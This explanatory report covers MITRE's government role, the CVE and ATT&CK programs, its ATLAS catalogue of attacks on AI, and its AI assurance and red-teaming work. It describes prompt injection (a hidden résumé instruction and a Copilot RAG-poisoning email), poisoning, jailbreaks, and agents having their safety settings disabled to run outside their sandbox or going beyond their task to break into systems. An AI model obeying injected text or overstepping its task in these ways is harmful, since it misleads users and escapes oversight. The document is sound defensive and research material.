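# MITRE and AI security: the ATLAS framework, AI assurance and red-teaming for the US government

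## What is MITRE, and why does the US government turn to it on AI?

MITRE is an American nonprofit company that does research and engineering for the US government. It has headquarters in Bedford, Massachusetts, and McLean, Virginia, and about 10,000 employees. Nearly all of its income comes from federal agencies. Computer security specialists know it for CVE, a public list of software flaws, and ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods that hackers use. It also maintains ATLAS, a similar catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and helps agencies test the AI they buy or build. Agencies bring this work to MITRE largely because of its legal position. Its engineers are allowed to see data that an agency would not show an ordinary contractor, and MITRE has no AI product to sell.

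### From air defense to six research centers

In the 1950s Lincoln Laboratory, a defense laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked on the radar and computers for SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment). SAGE was an air-defense network for spotting incoming bombers and guiding fighters toward them. The Air Force needed an engineering organization to make the parts work as one system but struggled to find a commercial company for the job. In 1958 a group of the laboratory's staff moved to a new nonprofit, MITRE, to do that work.

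MITRE still works in much the same way, as the operator of federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rulebook for purchasing, lets an agency set up an FFRDC for a long-term need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. The agency sponsors the center, and a university or company runs it under an agreement of up to five years, which the sponsor can renew after a review. The sponsor can assign tasks without holding a competition for each one, and it pays for them out of its own budget, usually by reimbursing the costs and adding a fee. In August 2025, for example, the Air Force awarded MITRE $583.9 million to keep running its defense center through September 2026.

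The regulation gives an FFRDC more access than a normal contract would, including access to sensitive government data and suppliers' proprietary data. If the Air Force wants an engineer's opinion of two competing radar designs, for example, neither manufacturer will hand its drawings to a firm that might bid against it next year. The center must therefore avoid conflicts of interest, disclose its affairs to its sponsor, and stay out of competitions for other federal work. MITRE's *R&D Centers* states that FFRDCs cannot manufacture products or compete directly with industry. The same reasoning applies to AI, where a useful test may require a vendor's model, an agency's classified data, or both.

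In the 1990s private companies complained that MITRE had an unfair advantage in bidding for civilian contracts, and in 1996 MITRE moved its non-FFRDC work into a separate company, now called Noblis. Private firms can still work with MITRE on shared problems. In 2019 MITRE launched a foundation, MITRE Engenuity, whose Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) brings companies together to fund and carry out security research.

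MITRE now runs six of the 41 FFRDCs. The sponsors listed below come from its website and match those in its December 2025 factsheet (MITRE, 2025).

| Center | Sponsor |
|---|---|
| National Security Engineering Center | Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War |
| Center for Advanced Aviation System Development | Federal Aviation Administration |
| Center for Enterprise Modernization | Treasury and Internal Revenue Service (IRS); co-sponsors are Veterans Affairs, the Social Security Administration and the Department of Commerce |
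| Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute | Department of Homeland Security |
| The Health FFRDC | Department of Health and Human Services |
| National Cybersecurity FFRDC | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |

### Money, leadership and the cuts of 2025

MITRE reported revenue of $2.48 billion and expenses of $2.40 billion for 2024, according to the tax return in ProPublica's *The Mitre Corporation*. Government money made up $2.46 billion of that revenue, or about 99 percent, according to Impala's *The MITRE Corporation*. The next largest source, membership dues, brought in less than $10 million. Salaries and benefits account for 80 percent of expenses, so when agencies cancel work, MITRE has little to cut except staff.

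Mark Peters, a specialist in nuclear energy and national security, became MITRE's president and chief executive in September 2024. He still held the post in July 2026, when he argued for reorganizing American science around specific national problems (Edwards, 2026, *Mark Peters on Realigning S&T Orgs With National Missions*). Rodney Slater chairs the board, Charles Clancy is chief technology officer, and Wen Masters leads a Center for AI, Cyber and Design.

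Peters had been in charge for about four months when the Trump administration began to cancel federal contracts. Between late January and March 24, 2025, agencies including the National Institutes of Health, the IRS, the Social Security Administration and the Federal Emergency Management Agency ended 11 contracts with MITRE, according to *NoVa govcon firm Mitre to lay off 442 employees* (JoJack, 2025). The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body, valued the contracts at $28.5 million. That figure is unreliable, since a *New York Times* analysis had found DOGE's published data full of accounting errors. On April 2, MITRE notified the state of Virginia that it would lay off 442 people in McLean.

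The cancelled contracts can hardly explain all of those layoffs. Taken at face value, the contracts' $28.5 million is a little over 1 percent of MITRE's 2024 revenue, while the 442 people laid off are more than 4 percent of its staff. In an interview for Nextgov/FCW's *Industry layoffs mount as cancelled contracts and DOGE efforts take hold* (2025), Peters said that MITRE had counted on a certain amount of new work that year and that the government's priorities had changed. Some of the jobs were also in consulting, which he said MITRE had drifted into and should leave. He did not want MITRE to look like "consultants or a kind of job shop," and wanted it to return to running its research centers and to "hard engineering."

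By 2026 MITRE's mix of customers had changed a good deal. The trade publication Washington Technology ranks federal contractors each year by their government business. MITRE's civilian total fell by 41 percent, from $807 million in the publication's *2025 Top 100* (2025) to $475 million in its *2026 Top 100* (2026). Defense work grew by 9 percent over the same period, to $1.32 billion. The ranking uses a different measure from the tax return, and its totals are lower. Audit filings show a smaller decline, with MITRE spending $2.27 billion of federal money in 2025, down from $2.41 billion the year before, according to ProcurementExpress' *The Mitre Corporation*. Both editions of the ranking list 10,000 staff, a figure too rounded to show whether MITRE has refilled the jobs it cut.

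### The CVE contract

Two weeks after the layoff notice, MITRE came within hours of losing the contract for its best-known public service, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program. Since 1999, CVE has given each publicly known security flaw a standard identifier, so that a software company, a hospital and a government agency can be sure they mean the same flaw. MITRE operates the program for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security.

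On April 15, 2025, news broke that federal funding for the CVE program would run out the next day. Yosry Barsoum, the MITRE vice president responsible for homeland security work, had written to the program's board to warn of damage to national vulnerability databases, security tools, incident response and critical infrastructure. MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity that the website would stay up but that no new entries would appear after April 16 (*Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database*, 2025). Late that night, CISA used an option to extend the contract (Nextgov/FCW, *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*, 2025). The extension ran for 11 months.

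CISA disputes that money was the problem. Matt Hartman, then its acting head of cybersecurity, called the episode "a contract administration issue" that the agency had resolved before any lapse. Another CISA official later blamed a broad internal review of contracts for delaying the renewal, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). Both sides may be right, since an agency can have the money in its budget and still fail to sign in time, which affects the contractor in the same way as a lack of funding.

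CVE is no longer in immediate danger of losing its funding. In January 2026 the CVE Board (2026) said in its minutes that there would be no "funding cliff" in March, when the extension was due to end. According to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026), CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract, and unnamed sources said that CVE now had a protected line in CISA's budget. Board member Pete Allor said the program had previously competed with other projects for leftover money.

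The contract's terms are secret, even from the people who advise the program, so outsiders cannot check what CISA pays for CVE or what performance it requires in return. One board member has repeatedly asked at meetings to see the contract, and MITRE has refused each time, citing legal protections. As of March 2026, a freedom of information request for it had gone unanswered. The board is mostly advisory, and MITRE has the final say over operations.

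As of August 2026, MITRE still operated the CVE program and CISA was its only federal sponsor. Two members of Congress had proposed an amendment to write the program into law and create a 15-member board to set its policies, but the House Rules Committee blocked a vote on it. Growth in the number of entries is now the more pressing concern. O'Flaherty (2026) reports in *CISA's CVE program shake-up* that the program had published more than 67,000 entries by mid-September 2026, with 96,000 forecast for the full year, and that researchers who use AI to find flaws are driving the increase. CISA has announced a trial in which selected AI companies assign identifiers to the flaws their own models find. In September it also published a plan to improve the quality of the records. Starks (2026) reports in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that outside experts doubted the plan, partly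 because CISA had not released baseline figures for measuring progress.

### ATT&CK and the value of a shared vocabulary

A CVE entry identifies a flaw in a product but doesn't describe what an intruder does before and after using it. MITRE built ATT&CK to catalogue that behavior. The work began in 2013 with an experiment on one of MITRE's networks, in which some staff played intruders and others tried to detect them. MITRE published the catalogue in 2015.

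ATT&CK sorts an attacker's behavior into tactics, which are goals at each stage of an attack, and techniques, which are methods of reaching those goals. For example, "initial access" is the tactic of getting into a network. Phishing is one technique for doing so, and a phishing email with a malicious attachment is a sub-technique, a narrower version of the same method. Each entry has its own code and a page with real cases and ways to detect and block the method.

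Describing how attackers behave is useful because their behavior is harder to change than the fingerprints security software traditionally looked for, such as a known malicious file or server address. An attacker can replace either of those in minutes, but giving up a familiar way of stealing passwords requires new tools and training. A defense aimed at the method therefore tends to last longer.

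The common names also let defenders combine work from different sources. For example, a bank's security team might read a report about a group that robs banks. If the report lists the group's methods by their ATT&CK codes, the team can compare them with the methods its own software detects, find the gaps and rehearse those attacks first. Without the codes, someone would have to translate between each security vendor's own terms. One limit is that MITRE draws the entries mostly from public reports of real intrusions, so a new method appears only after someone has used it and been caught. Another is that a single technique can cover dozens of variants, and software that catches one may miss the rest.

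The current version came out on October 13, 2026. It has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company and government networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), with separate sets for phones and industrial control systems. The release added techniques that involve AI and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. MITRE keeps a separate catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems themselves.

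### How attacks on AI differ

Most hacking exploits a mistake in a program, which programmers can fix by correcting the code. An AI model is harder to fix this way because nobody wrote its behavior line by line. It learned that behavior from examples, and many attacks use the inputs and data it is designed to accept. Four kinds of attack are common.

Evasion means misleading a finished model by altering its input, without changing the model itself. A few stickers on a stop sign might cause a car's camera system to classify it as a speed limit sign, though any human driver would still stop. The attacker looks for a small change δ to an input x such that the model's output for x + δ differs from its output for x.

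In a poisoning attack, the damage happens earlier, while the model is learning. For example, if an email service trains its spam filter on its users' reports, a spammer can open thousands of accounts and mark his own advertisements as "not spam", which teaches the filter to let them through. Poisoning can be hard to notice because the filter may still work normally for all other mail.

Extraction means stealing from an AI system by asking it questions. A rival could send a paid translation service a million sentences and train a cheap imitation on the answers, without breaking into the company's computers. Questions can also draw out pieces of the training data, such as a private phone number that a chatbot memorized.

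Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it has to process as one stream of text, and cannot reliably distinguish them. For example, a job applicant might add a line to a résumé, in white text on a white background, that says to rank this candidate first. A human recruiter would not see the line, but an AI screening tool may follow the instruction. The risk is greater when the model can also send email or spend money, because the hidden text can then trigger those actions.

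Agencies that want to know how an AI system will hold up against such attacks, and against ordinary failures, ask MITRE for AI assurance and AI red-teaming. MITRE uses "AI assurance" to mean finding, assessing and managing an AI system's risks throughout its life, so that the system works for the people with a stake in it. AI red-teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does.

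## How does ATLAS describe attacks on AI, and how complete is it?

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A team testing an AI system can use it to choose which attacks to try. It classifies attacks by tactic and technique, using the same system as ATT&CK. MITRE publishes it as a data file, so outsiders can count the entries and check their dates.

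### From a 2020 chart to monthly releases

ATLAS began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a chart of attacks on machine learning that MITRE made with Microsoft and other organizations. Cardiff University, Citadel AI, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and others joined them for a second version in spring 2021. The group also renamed the chart ATLAS, which MITRE hoped would encourage more people to use it. ATLAS launched with 13 case studies, each describing one incident or research demonstration.

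The early entries dealt mostly with models that classify things, such as malware detectors and face recognition systems. In November 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release, MITRE (2023) and Microsoft added attacks on language models. Most of the entries on AI agents date from September 2025 or later. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as email, a web browser or a company database.

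The table compares three releases of ATLAS. The 2021 figures come from MITRE's *October 2021* (2021), and the 2025 figures come from MITRE's release notes. The last row is a count of the entries in the July 2026 data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026).

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | none |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 |
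| July 2026 | 16 | 101 | 77 | 37 |

The number of case studies rose from 15 to 33 between the first two releases.

The number of tactics is a poor measure of ATLAS's growth. MITRE imported 14 of the 16 tactics in the 2021 release from ATT&CK. The total was 15 in September 2025 and returned to 16 that fall, when MITRE added Lateral Movement, an attacker's spread from one system to others. The number of techniques is a better measure, although some of the increase comes from dividing existing entries. In July 2026, for example, MITRE added three sub-techniques to a four-month-old entry on poisoned agent tools.

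### What an entry contains

Two of the 16 tactics have no counterpart in ATT&CK. AI Model Access covers the ways an attacker can reach a model. He might have a complete copy of it, send it questions through a paid service, or merely control something its camera will see. AI Attack Staging covers preparation against a particular model, such as training an imitation of it and practicing on that. The victim is unlikely to notice this work, because the attacker can do much of it on his own computers.

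Every entry has a code. Prompt injection is AML.T0051, for example, and AML.T0051.001 is its indirect form, in which the attacker's instructions reach the model through a web page or document. About a fifth of the technique entries link to a matching entry in the older ATT&CK catalogue, which helps security teams that already use it.

ATLAS labels techniques by the systems they apply to: predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI, or "enterprise", meaning the ordinary company systems around a model. Of the 178 techniques and sub-techniques in the July 2026 file, 27 apply only to agents. Another 49 have only the enterprise label. Many of these are familiar hacking methods, such as using stolen passwords, and an attacker may be able to steal a model with them alone.

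The 37 mitigations range from company policies to changes in how engineers train a model. MITRE notes the limits of some of them. Restricting the number of requests per user, for instance, makes copying a model slower and more expensive, but MITRE warns that it may not stop an attack that needs only a few requests.

Since September 2025 the data file has also given each technique a maturity grade, which indicates how strong the evidence for it is.

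| Grade | Meaning | Entries in July 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | It has worked in a research or academic setting | 18 | 10% |
| Demonstrated | It has worked in an exercise against a realistic AI system | 92 | 52% |
| Realized | A real attacker has used it | 68 | 38% |

More than 60 percent of the entries therefore rest on research and exercises. The share is higher among the entries that apply only to agents, because MITRE grades 8 of those 27 as Realized.

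MITRE classes 23 of the first 30 ATLAS case studies as exercises and the other 7 as incidents. One of those incidents was not really an attack in the usual sense. It was a security firm's discovery that the face recognition company Clearview AI had left its source code exposed.

### Two case studies, step by step

One of the seven incidents is a fraud against a Shanghai tax office, which used face recognition to verify logins. According to MITRE's record, two people got past the check with a "camera hijack", feeding the software prepared images instead of the live picture. They then set up a shell company and sent invoices through the tax system to supposed clients. The scheme began in 2018 and brought in $77 million.

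The pair reached the face recognition model through the tax office's own login service. In ATLAS's terms, the tactic, or goal, of this step was AI Model Access, and the technique was AI-Enabled Product or Service. Fooling the model fits the technique Evade AI Model, used here for the tactic of Initial Access. The false invoices were ordinary fraud that needed no knowledge of AI, and they come under the tactic of Impact, as Financial Harm.

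Two of ATLAS's mitigations apply to this case. One is software that detects faked images and video, which MITRE recommends particularly for identity checks. The other is a second, independent sensor, such as a depth sensor, so that a flat image is not enough. The extra sensor would help less if the attacker controlled the whole phone, because they might be able to fake the sensor's data too.

A MITRE fact sheet (2023) also uses the fraud as its example of why AI security matters. But the evidence for the fraud is fairly thin. The record lists a team at the Chinese payments company Ant Group as its source and cites one newspaper article.

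The second case is an exercise from August 2024 against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office workers. Copilot answers questions by searching a company's email and documents and passing what it finds to a language model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Researchers at Zenity, a company that sells security software for AI agents, showed that an outsider could exploit this method by sending one email. The steps fit ATLAS's definitions as follows.

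| Step | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers write an email that seems to answer a question about a supplier's bank details but gives the attacker's account | Resource Development | Retrieval Content Crafting |
| Copilot adds the email to the material it searches | Persistence | RAG Poisoning |
| An employee asks for the bank details, and Copilot finds the email and follows instructions in it | Execution | LLM Prompt Injection |
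| Copilot gives the false account with a reference that makes it look reliable | Defense Evasion | LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation |
| The employee may send money to the wrong account | Impact | Financial Harm |

Breaking the attack into steps shows where a defense would help. One ATLAS mitigation is to block an agent's tools, or ask the user for approval, once text from an untrusted source has reached the model. That would do little here, because the attack only needs Copilot to search and answer, and the employee makes the payment. ATLAS's guardrails for generative AI include an earlier defense, which is to filter out untrusted documents before the model reads them. Microsoft said at the time that it was investigating the reports and improving its protections.

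### Where the entries come from

Much of ATLAS's recent growth came from Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) started in 2024. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits the project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies. The project also made it easier for outsiders to propose entries and moved ATLAS to monthly releases.

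Sixteen companies contributed to this phase of Secure AI. They include five banks (Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds, National Australia Bank and Standard Chartered), four security companies (AttackIQ, CrowdStrike, Ensign InfoSecurity and Fortinet) and a hospital operator, HCA Healthcare. The others are Booz Allen Hamilton, Fujitsu, Microsoft, Siemens, Sopra Steria and Verizon Business.

Zenity worked with MITRE on the first large set of agent techniques. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists 14 of them, which matches the number of entries in the data file dated September 30, 2025. The techniques include planting false memories in an agent, changing its settings, and making it send private data out through one of its own tools.

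ATLAS depends on companies being willing to describe attacks, and a company that has lost money or customer data may prefer to keep quiet. In its 2023 fact sheet, MITRE said it was building on its experience with protected and anonymized reporting so that companies could share AI incidents without exposing themselves. The public case studies can include only what someone has agreed to publish, so their number is a poor guide to how often attacks happen.

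MITRE also investigates some incidents itself. In February 2026 it reported on attacks involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. The team matched the incidents to ATLAS techniques and diagrammed the order of the steps. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls the techniques the attackers relied on "chokepoints". A defender who blocks a step that several attacks share stops all of them.

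Sundar's announcement does not name the chokepoints, but the data file gives some idea of the attacks involved. Six entries date from January 30, 2026, ten days before the announcement, and several closely fit an agent like OpenClaw. One covers poisoned tools that a victim's agent acquires and uses. Another covers an attacker who controls a victim's computer remotely through an agent running on it. A third covers switching off an agent's safety settings so that its commands run outside the sealed environment meant to contain them.

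### Delays, errors and thin coverage

ATLAS has often been slow to record new attacks. In August 2023 a researcher showed that employees would join fake company accounts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and upload their models to those accounts. ATLAS added the case study in April 2025, 20 months later. It took seven months to add Zenity's Copilot exercise.

The delays have shortened in at least some cases. On November 3, 2025, Microsoft described malware that received its commands through an OpenAI service, so its traffic looked harmless. ATLAS had an entry for the method by December 24. Monthly releases should help if someone submits the evidence.

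A catalogue like ATLAS is meant to lag somewhat behind events. MITRE describes it as based on real-world attacks and "realistic demonstrations" by red teams and security groups. If it included every imaginable attack, users would have trouble finding the ones that had worked. This is a good reason for a delay of several weeks, but a weaker one for leaving out a public demonstration for more than a year.

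It also doesn't excuse errors in the entries. In April 2026 MITRE added a sub-technique for phishing with deepfakes, which are faked voices or videos of real people. The description cites actual crimes, including the reported theft of $25 million from the engineering firm Arup, yet MITRE grades the method as only Feasible. MITRE grades the parent entry, ordinary phishing, as Realized, so the lower grade is hard to explain by saying that the criminals fooled people and did not attack an AI system.

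Another entry covers stolen login cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in to a website. Its text discusses chat histories and the control panels of AI agents, but its only label is "predictive AI". A company that filtered the catalogue for threats to agents would miss it. Mistakes like these are easy to fix, and they matter mainly because people use the grades and labels to decide what to read.

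ATLAS covers harmful content only briefly. It places such content under External Harms, where the entry on harm to society is a single sentence with one example, the exposure of children to vulgar content. The entry on jailbreaks, prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules, describes at length how attackers obtain forbidden output but covers the possible effects of that output in much less detail. A company worried mainly about abusive images or dangerous medical advice would need another guide.

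ATLAS also has thin coverage of systems in which several agents work together. No technique deals specifically with one agent deceiving another or with false messages between them. The closest is LLM Prompt Self-Replication, in which a prompt makes a model copy the prompt into its output, where other models may read it. Researchers demonstrated this in 2024 with a "worm" that spread between AI email assistants. Other entries mention shared tools and agents that keep delegating tasks to themselves, but a designer would have to combine these entries to identify the risks.

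ATLAS also does not rank attacks by likelihood or damage. Its maturity grade does not measure likelihood, because a technique earns the top grade whether criminals have used it once or use it every day. Some case studies give losses, such as the $77 million in Shanghai, but the technique entries have no field for severity. In red-teaming advice added in July 2026, MITRE tells teams to rank attacks by likelihood and severity for their own system.

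There is a case for letting users judge severity themselves. A poisoned document might be a nuisance for a school's homework assistant but a disaster for a hospital, so a single severity score could mislead both. A rough count of known incidents for each technique would still help a small organization decide where to start.

### Security companies as contributors

Companies that sell defenses have a reason to make the attacks they defend against look important. If ATLAS has many entries on agents, a company that protects agents can advertise how many of those entries its product covers. Zenity helped write the agent entries and carried out the Copilot exercise that illustrates several of the techniques.

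MITRE's grades offer some protection against this. In the July 2026 file, MITRE grades 13 of the 14 agent entries from September 2025 as Demonstrated and only one, the theft of data through an agent's tools, as Realized. The grades show that most of these entries described what researchers had done rather than what criminals were known to be doing. The entries still matter because criminals can read the same research.

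Excluding security companies would probably make the catalogue worse. They see attacks on many customers, and some have published weaknesses in their own products. The early case studies include exercises by Palo Alto Networks and Kaspersky against their own malware detectors. The banks in Secure AI buy defenses, so they would gain little from an exaggerated threat.

ATLAS could make a simple improvement by showing who proposed each technique. Its case studies name the people who carried out an attack and often those who reported it, but its technique entries have no field for contributors, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the catalogue came from companies with a commercial interest.

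### When the attacker is an AI

ATLAS covers attackers who use AI. One technique, Generate Malicious Commands, describes malware that uses a language model to generate its next instructions, and MITRE cites its use by the hacking group APT28. Another, Deploy AI Agent, covers an attacker who starts an agent inside the victim's network and gives it goals and tools. MITRE grades both techniques as Realized.

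The boundary between ATLAS and ATT&CK is not very clear, since MITRE's October 2026 release of ATT&CK also covers intruders who use AI. That makes sense if the target is an ordinary network and AI is one of the intruder's tools. But a defender who wants to know everything attackers do with AI now has to read both catalogues.

Neither arrangement covers an agent that attacks a system when nobody told it to. ATLAS's techniques assume an adversary, meaning a person or group with a goal, and Deploy AI Agent assumes that this adversary launched the agent. The entry notes that the adversary gives up some control by letting the agent make decisions. But an agent might break into a computer because that was the quickest way to finish a legitimate task. An investigator could still use ATLAS to describe many of the agent's steps, such as finding a password and using it to reach another machine. The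 catalogue has no technique for how such an attack begins, when an agent goes beyond the task its user gave it.

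## How does MITRE test and assure AI for government agencies?

An AI system can be attacked, but it can also fail on its own, or work as designed and still not help the people using it. In 2024 MITRE published a process for finding such problems before an agency starts using a system. It has since worked with defense officials to write a version for the Pentagon, and it has separate tools for red-teaming. Most of these methods are public, but few of the test results are.

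### The four steps, applied to a hospital robot

Robbins, Eris and colleagues (2024), in *AI Assurance*, illustrate the process with a prototype robot that measures hospital patients' vital signs. When a clinician gives it a task, the robot finds the patient's room, checks the patient's identity, takes the measurements with a camera and enters them in the medical record. MITRE bought the robot and wrote its software.

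Assessors first discover assurance needs, meaning what the system must do and what could go wrong. They look at the system's job, its surroundings, how people might misuse it and past problems with similar systems. MITRE's team noted that patients and clinicians would have to accept the robot, so it counted wasting their time as a risk even though that injures nobody.

The next step is to characterize and prioritize the risks, using rough estimates of how likely and how severe each one is. Two hazards stood out for the robot. If it mistook one patient for another, it would put the readings in the wrong record, and a doctor might then give the wrong treatment. It could also get lost, which would usually cause only a delay, but the team expected this to happen often.

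Assessors then evaluate the risks. For a finished system, they test each part alone, then the whole system, then the system with its users in realistic conditions. Early in a project, they might just show people a paper mock-up. The robot team's tests supported its first estimates.

The last step is to manage the risks. An agency can reduce a risk, avoid it, share it, or transfer it to someone else, and it should document whatever risk remains. The team gave the robot several ways to confirm a patient's identity, such as a wristband, name and date of birth, so that a mix-up would require several unlikely failures at once. It also added an indoor positioning system, similar to GPS, to check the robot's own estimate of its location.

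New parts can fail too, so the team repeated the steps. It identified 58 risks in the completed system and tested the robot in simulation, in operation and with human participants. It concluded that the risks were adequately controlled, although some components could still be improved.

That conclusion is hard to check. The paper does not report how many people took part in the tests, or how often the robot misidentified a patient or got lost, either before or after the changes. MITRE was also assessing its own software. The pilot suggests that the process can find real problems, but without a comparison there is no way to tell whether it finds more than a competent safety engineer would.

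### The AI Assurance Plan

Assessors record their work in a three-part AI Assurance Plan, which the system's owners keep up to date for as long as they use the system.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Assurance process management | The activities to carry out, their schedule and resources, who is responsible for them, and the organization's own AI policies |
| System characterization | The problem the system should solve, its expected uses, requirements that testers can check, and the risk assessment |
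| Life-cycle assurance implementation | Procedures for keeping records, controlling versions, making changes, handling problems, monitoring the system and testing it |

The robot team wrote procedures for the third part but did not put them into practice, so the pilot gives no evidence about how well the plan works after the first tests. One procedure required a review and automatic tests before anyone changed the software. Such procedures matter because a safe system can become unsafe after an update or when a hospital rearranges a ward.

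Robbins and colleagues built the process from existing risk management standards, including one for medical devices, and mostly changed the emphasis. Their process covers whether the system does its job well, including minor failures that harm nobody but make the system less useful. It also ranks risks by their effect on the agency's mission. For example, language models are known to invent facts, so a benefits office needs to know whether its model invents filing deadlines and how many people would lose money as a result.

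### What the other pilots found

MITRE ran four other pilots, which covered a policy search tool, a program that recommends courses of action, a biometric system and a microscope that uses AI to help find cancer. Slides by MITRE (2024) give some results for the microscope, which a private company had developed. When the team altered the microscope's images to imitate poor focus, uneven lighting and flaws in the lens, the AI had trouble identifying cells that might be cancerous. MITRE advised the company to refine the product before using it in a clinic.

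This is the most persuasive published result, because the team tested specific conditions that might occur in a real laboratory and reached an unwelcome conclusion. But the slides do not show how many cells the AI missed or how blurred the images had to be.

The slides also cover systems that check identity documents and match them to faces. MITRE found that the matching worked better for some demographic groups than for others, and that false data could fool the document checks. Where security matters most, it suggested looking up documents in an online database. MITRE again gave no error rates.

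Some of the problems had no obvious measure. In one pilot, the system's answers were of limited value because the developers had not captured enough expert knowledge of the subject. Robbins and colleagues note that a library of standard AI tests may not cover such a flaw. They also found the first step useful by itself, since a short report on a system's likely problems can help its developers early on.

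### The lab, the Landscape and the Sandbox

MITRE ran the pilots in its AI Assurance and Discovery Lab, which officially opened in McLean in March 2024. The lab has two rooms for watching people work with AI systems, software that records what they do, and a closed environment for testing applications built on language models. MITRE presented the lab as a possible blueprint for a national network, and a healthcare lab at the University of Massachusetts followed in April.

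One of the lab's tools is a map of the qualities that people want from AI. In *The AI Assurance Landscape*, Ward, Stanley and colleagues (2024) found about 50 documents on the subject, which often used different words for the same idea or one word for several ideas. They drew concepts from the ten most comprehensive documents and checked them against a sample of the others. The map has 11 categories, such as "safe", "private" and "effective", and 66 more specific needs. The 66 appear to include repeats, since "transparent" comes under at least six categories.

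The Landscape is useful mainly as a checklist for the first step of the process. For instance, a hospital and a software supplier might both ask for a "reliable" system, when the hospital means one that never endangers a patient and the supplier means one that rarely crashes. The Landscape gives no guidance on how much reliability is enough or what to do when two needs conflict. Ward and colleagues tried it with stakeholders they do not name.

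The Federal AI Sandbox is a supercomputer in Ashburn, Virginia, that agencies can use to train and test their own models. It began operating in late 2024 and has 248 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to MITRE's *Pioneering the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That is far too few to train a leading commercial model, but enough to adapt an existing one or train a specialized one. The Sandbox can hold sensitive but unclassified information. Agencies get access through their contracts with any of MITRE's six research centers.

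In October 2024, MITRE (2024) announced that the first projects would be models for weather forecasting, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and government benefits. NVIDIA's *MITRE's Federal AI Sandbox Unleashes AI's Potential for Public Good* says the weather project involves the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and its National Weather Service. The aim is to forecast ocean weather at one-kilometer resolution. NVIDIA supplied the computer and has an interest in its success, and the article does not compare the new forecasts with existing ones.

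Few other users are publicly known. MITRE does not name any agency in its accounts of its five assurance pilots. The National Institutes of Health has worked with MITRE's health center on AI assurance for medical research, but it is unclear whether that work used the McLean lab.

### Claims and evidence at the Pentagon

Military systems usually go through separate reviews for safety, cybersecurity, performance and law, which can miss a problem that no single review covers. For example, a safety board might approve a robot's mechanical parts, and security testers might find no way to break into its software. Both may miss that a misleading pattern in front of its camera could make it move dangerously.

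*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining these reviews in a single argument. Five of its seven authors worked for the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, one for Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, and one, Ariel Kapusta, for MITRE. Kapusta had also helped write the 2024 process.

The framework starts from the broad claim that a system, within the limits set for its use, will do what its owners intend, without unacceptable risks, for as long as they use it. Developers divide this into smaller claims and support each with evidence and an argument that connects the two. For a drone that identifies vehicles, one claim might be that it can distinguish a tank from a bus at night, and the evidence would be a set of night tests. In the argument, developers would have to explain why the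 test sites were similar enough to the places where the drone will fly.

The work has three phases:

- **Prepare:** developers describe the system, write the claims and agree on what evidence would support them.
- **Establish:** they test and improve the system until the people responsible accept the case for it.
- **Maintain:** they monitor the system in use and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and when new risks appear.

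An explicit argument makes gaps easier to see. If all the drone's night tests took place in a desert, a reviewer can ask about forests. But the framework sets no pass mark, and developers establish the criteria by which others will judge their system. That flexibility makes sense for a method meant to cover both office software and weapons, but a program under pressure to deliver could set itself an easy test. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programs will need more detail before they can use the framework.

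MITRE has also worked for the Pentagon office that oversees developmental testing, the testing of systems that are still being built. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) proposes checklists about how a team designs and builds its system, and the answers shape the test plan. For example, testers should test up to the hardware's limits if the developers have defined them, and otherwise until the hardware fails.

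This "trustworthiness metric" measures the development process, not how the system behaves. A team could have a procedure for every item and still build an inaccurate model. The checklists are probably more useful for showing testers where to look, especially those new to AI. The search for partners to try them out was still under way in September 2025.

### Red-teaming and attack emulation

MITRE's *Creating an AI Red Team to Protect Critical Infrastructure* is closer to a proposal than a report on an existing team. In it, Mikel Rodriguez, who oversaw MITRE's decision science research, argues for a red team that doesn't belong to any single agency or company. The team would study known attacks, estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do, and base its advice on measurements. Rodriguez warns that much of the evidence on AI attacks uses academic measures that may mean little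 in real operations. The article does not describe a test of any power company, hospital or transport system.

MITRE's free, open-source program Caldera imitates attackers on ordinary networks, using methods from ATT&CK. Arsenal, a plug-in that MITRE developed with Microsoft, adds techniques from ATLAS. A red team can use these tools to automate parts of a known attack and repeat the same attack after the developers have changed their defenses. Like ATT&CK and ATLAS, Caldera covers only known methods, so a human tester still has to look for new ones.

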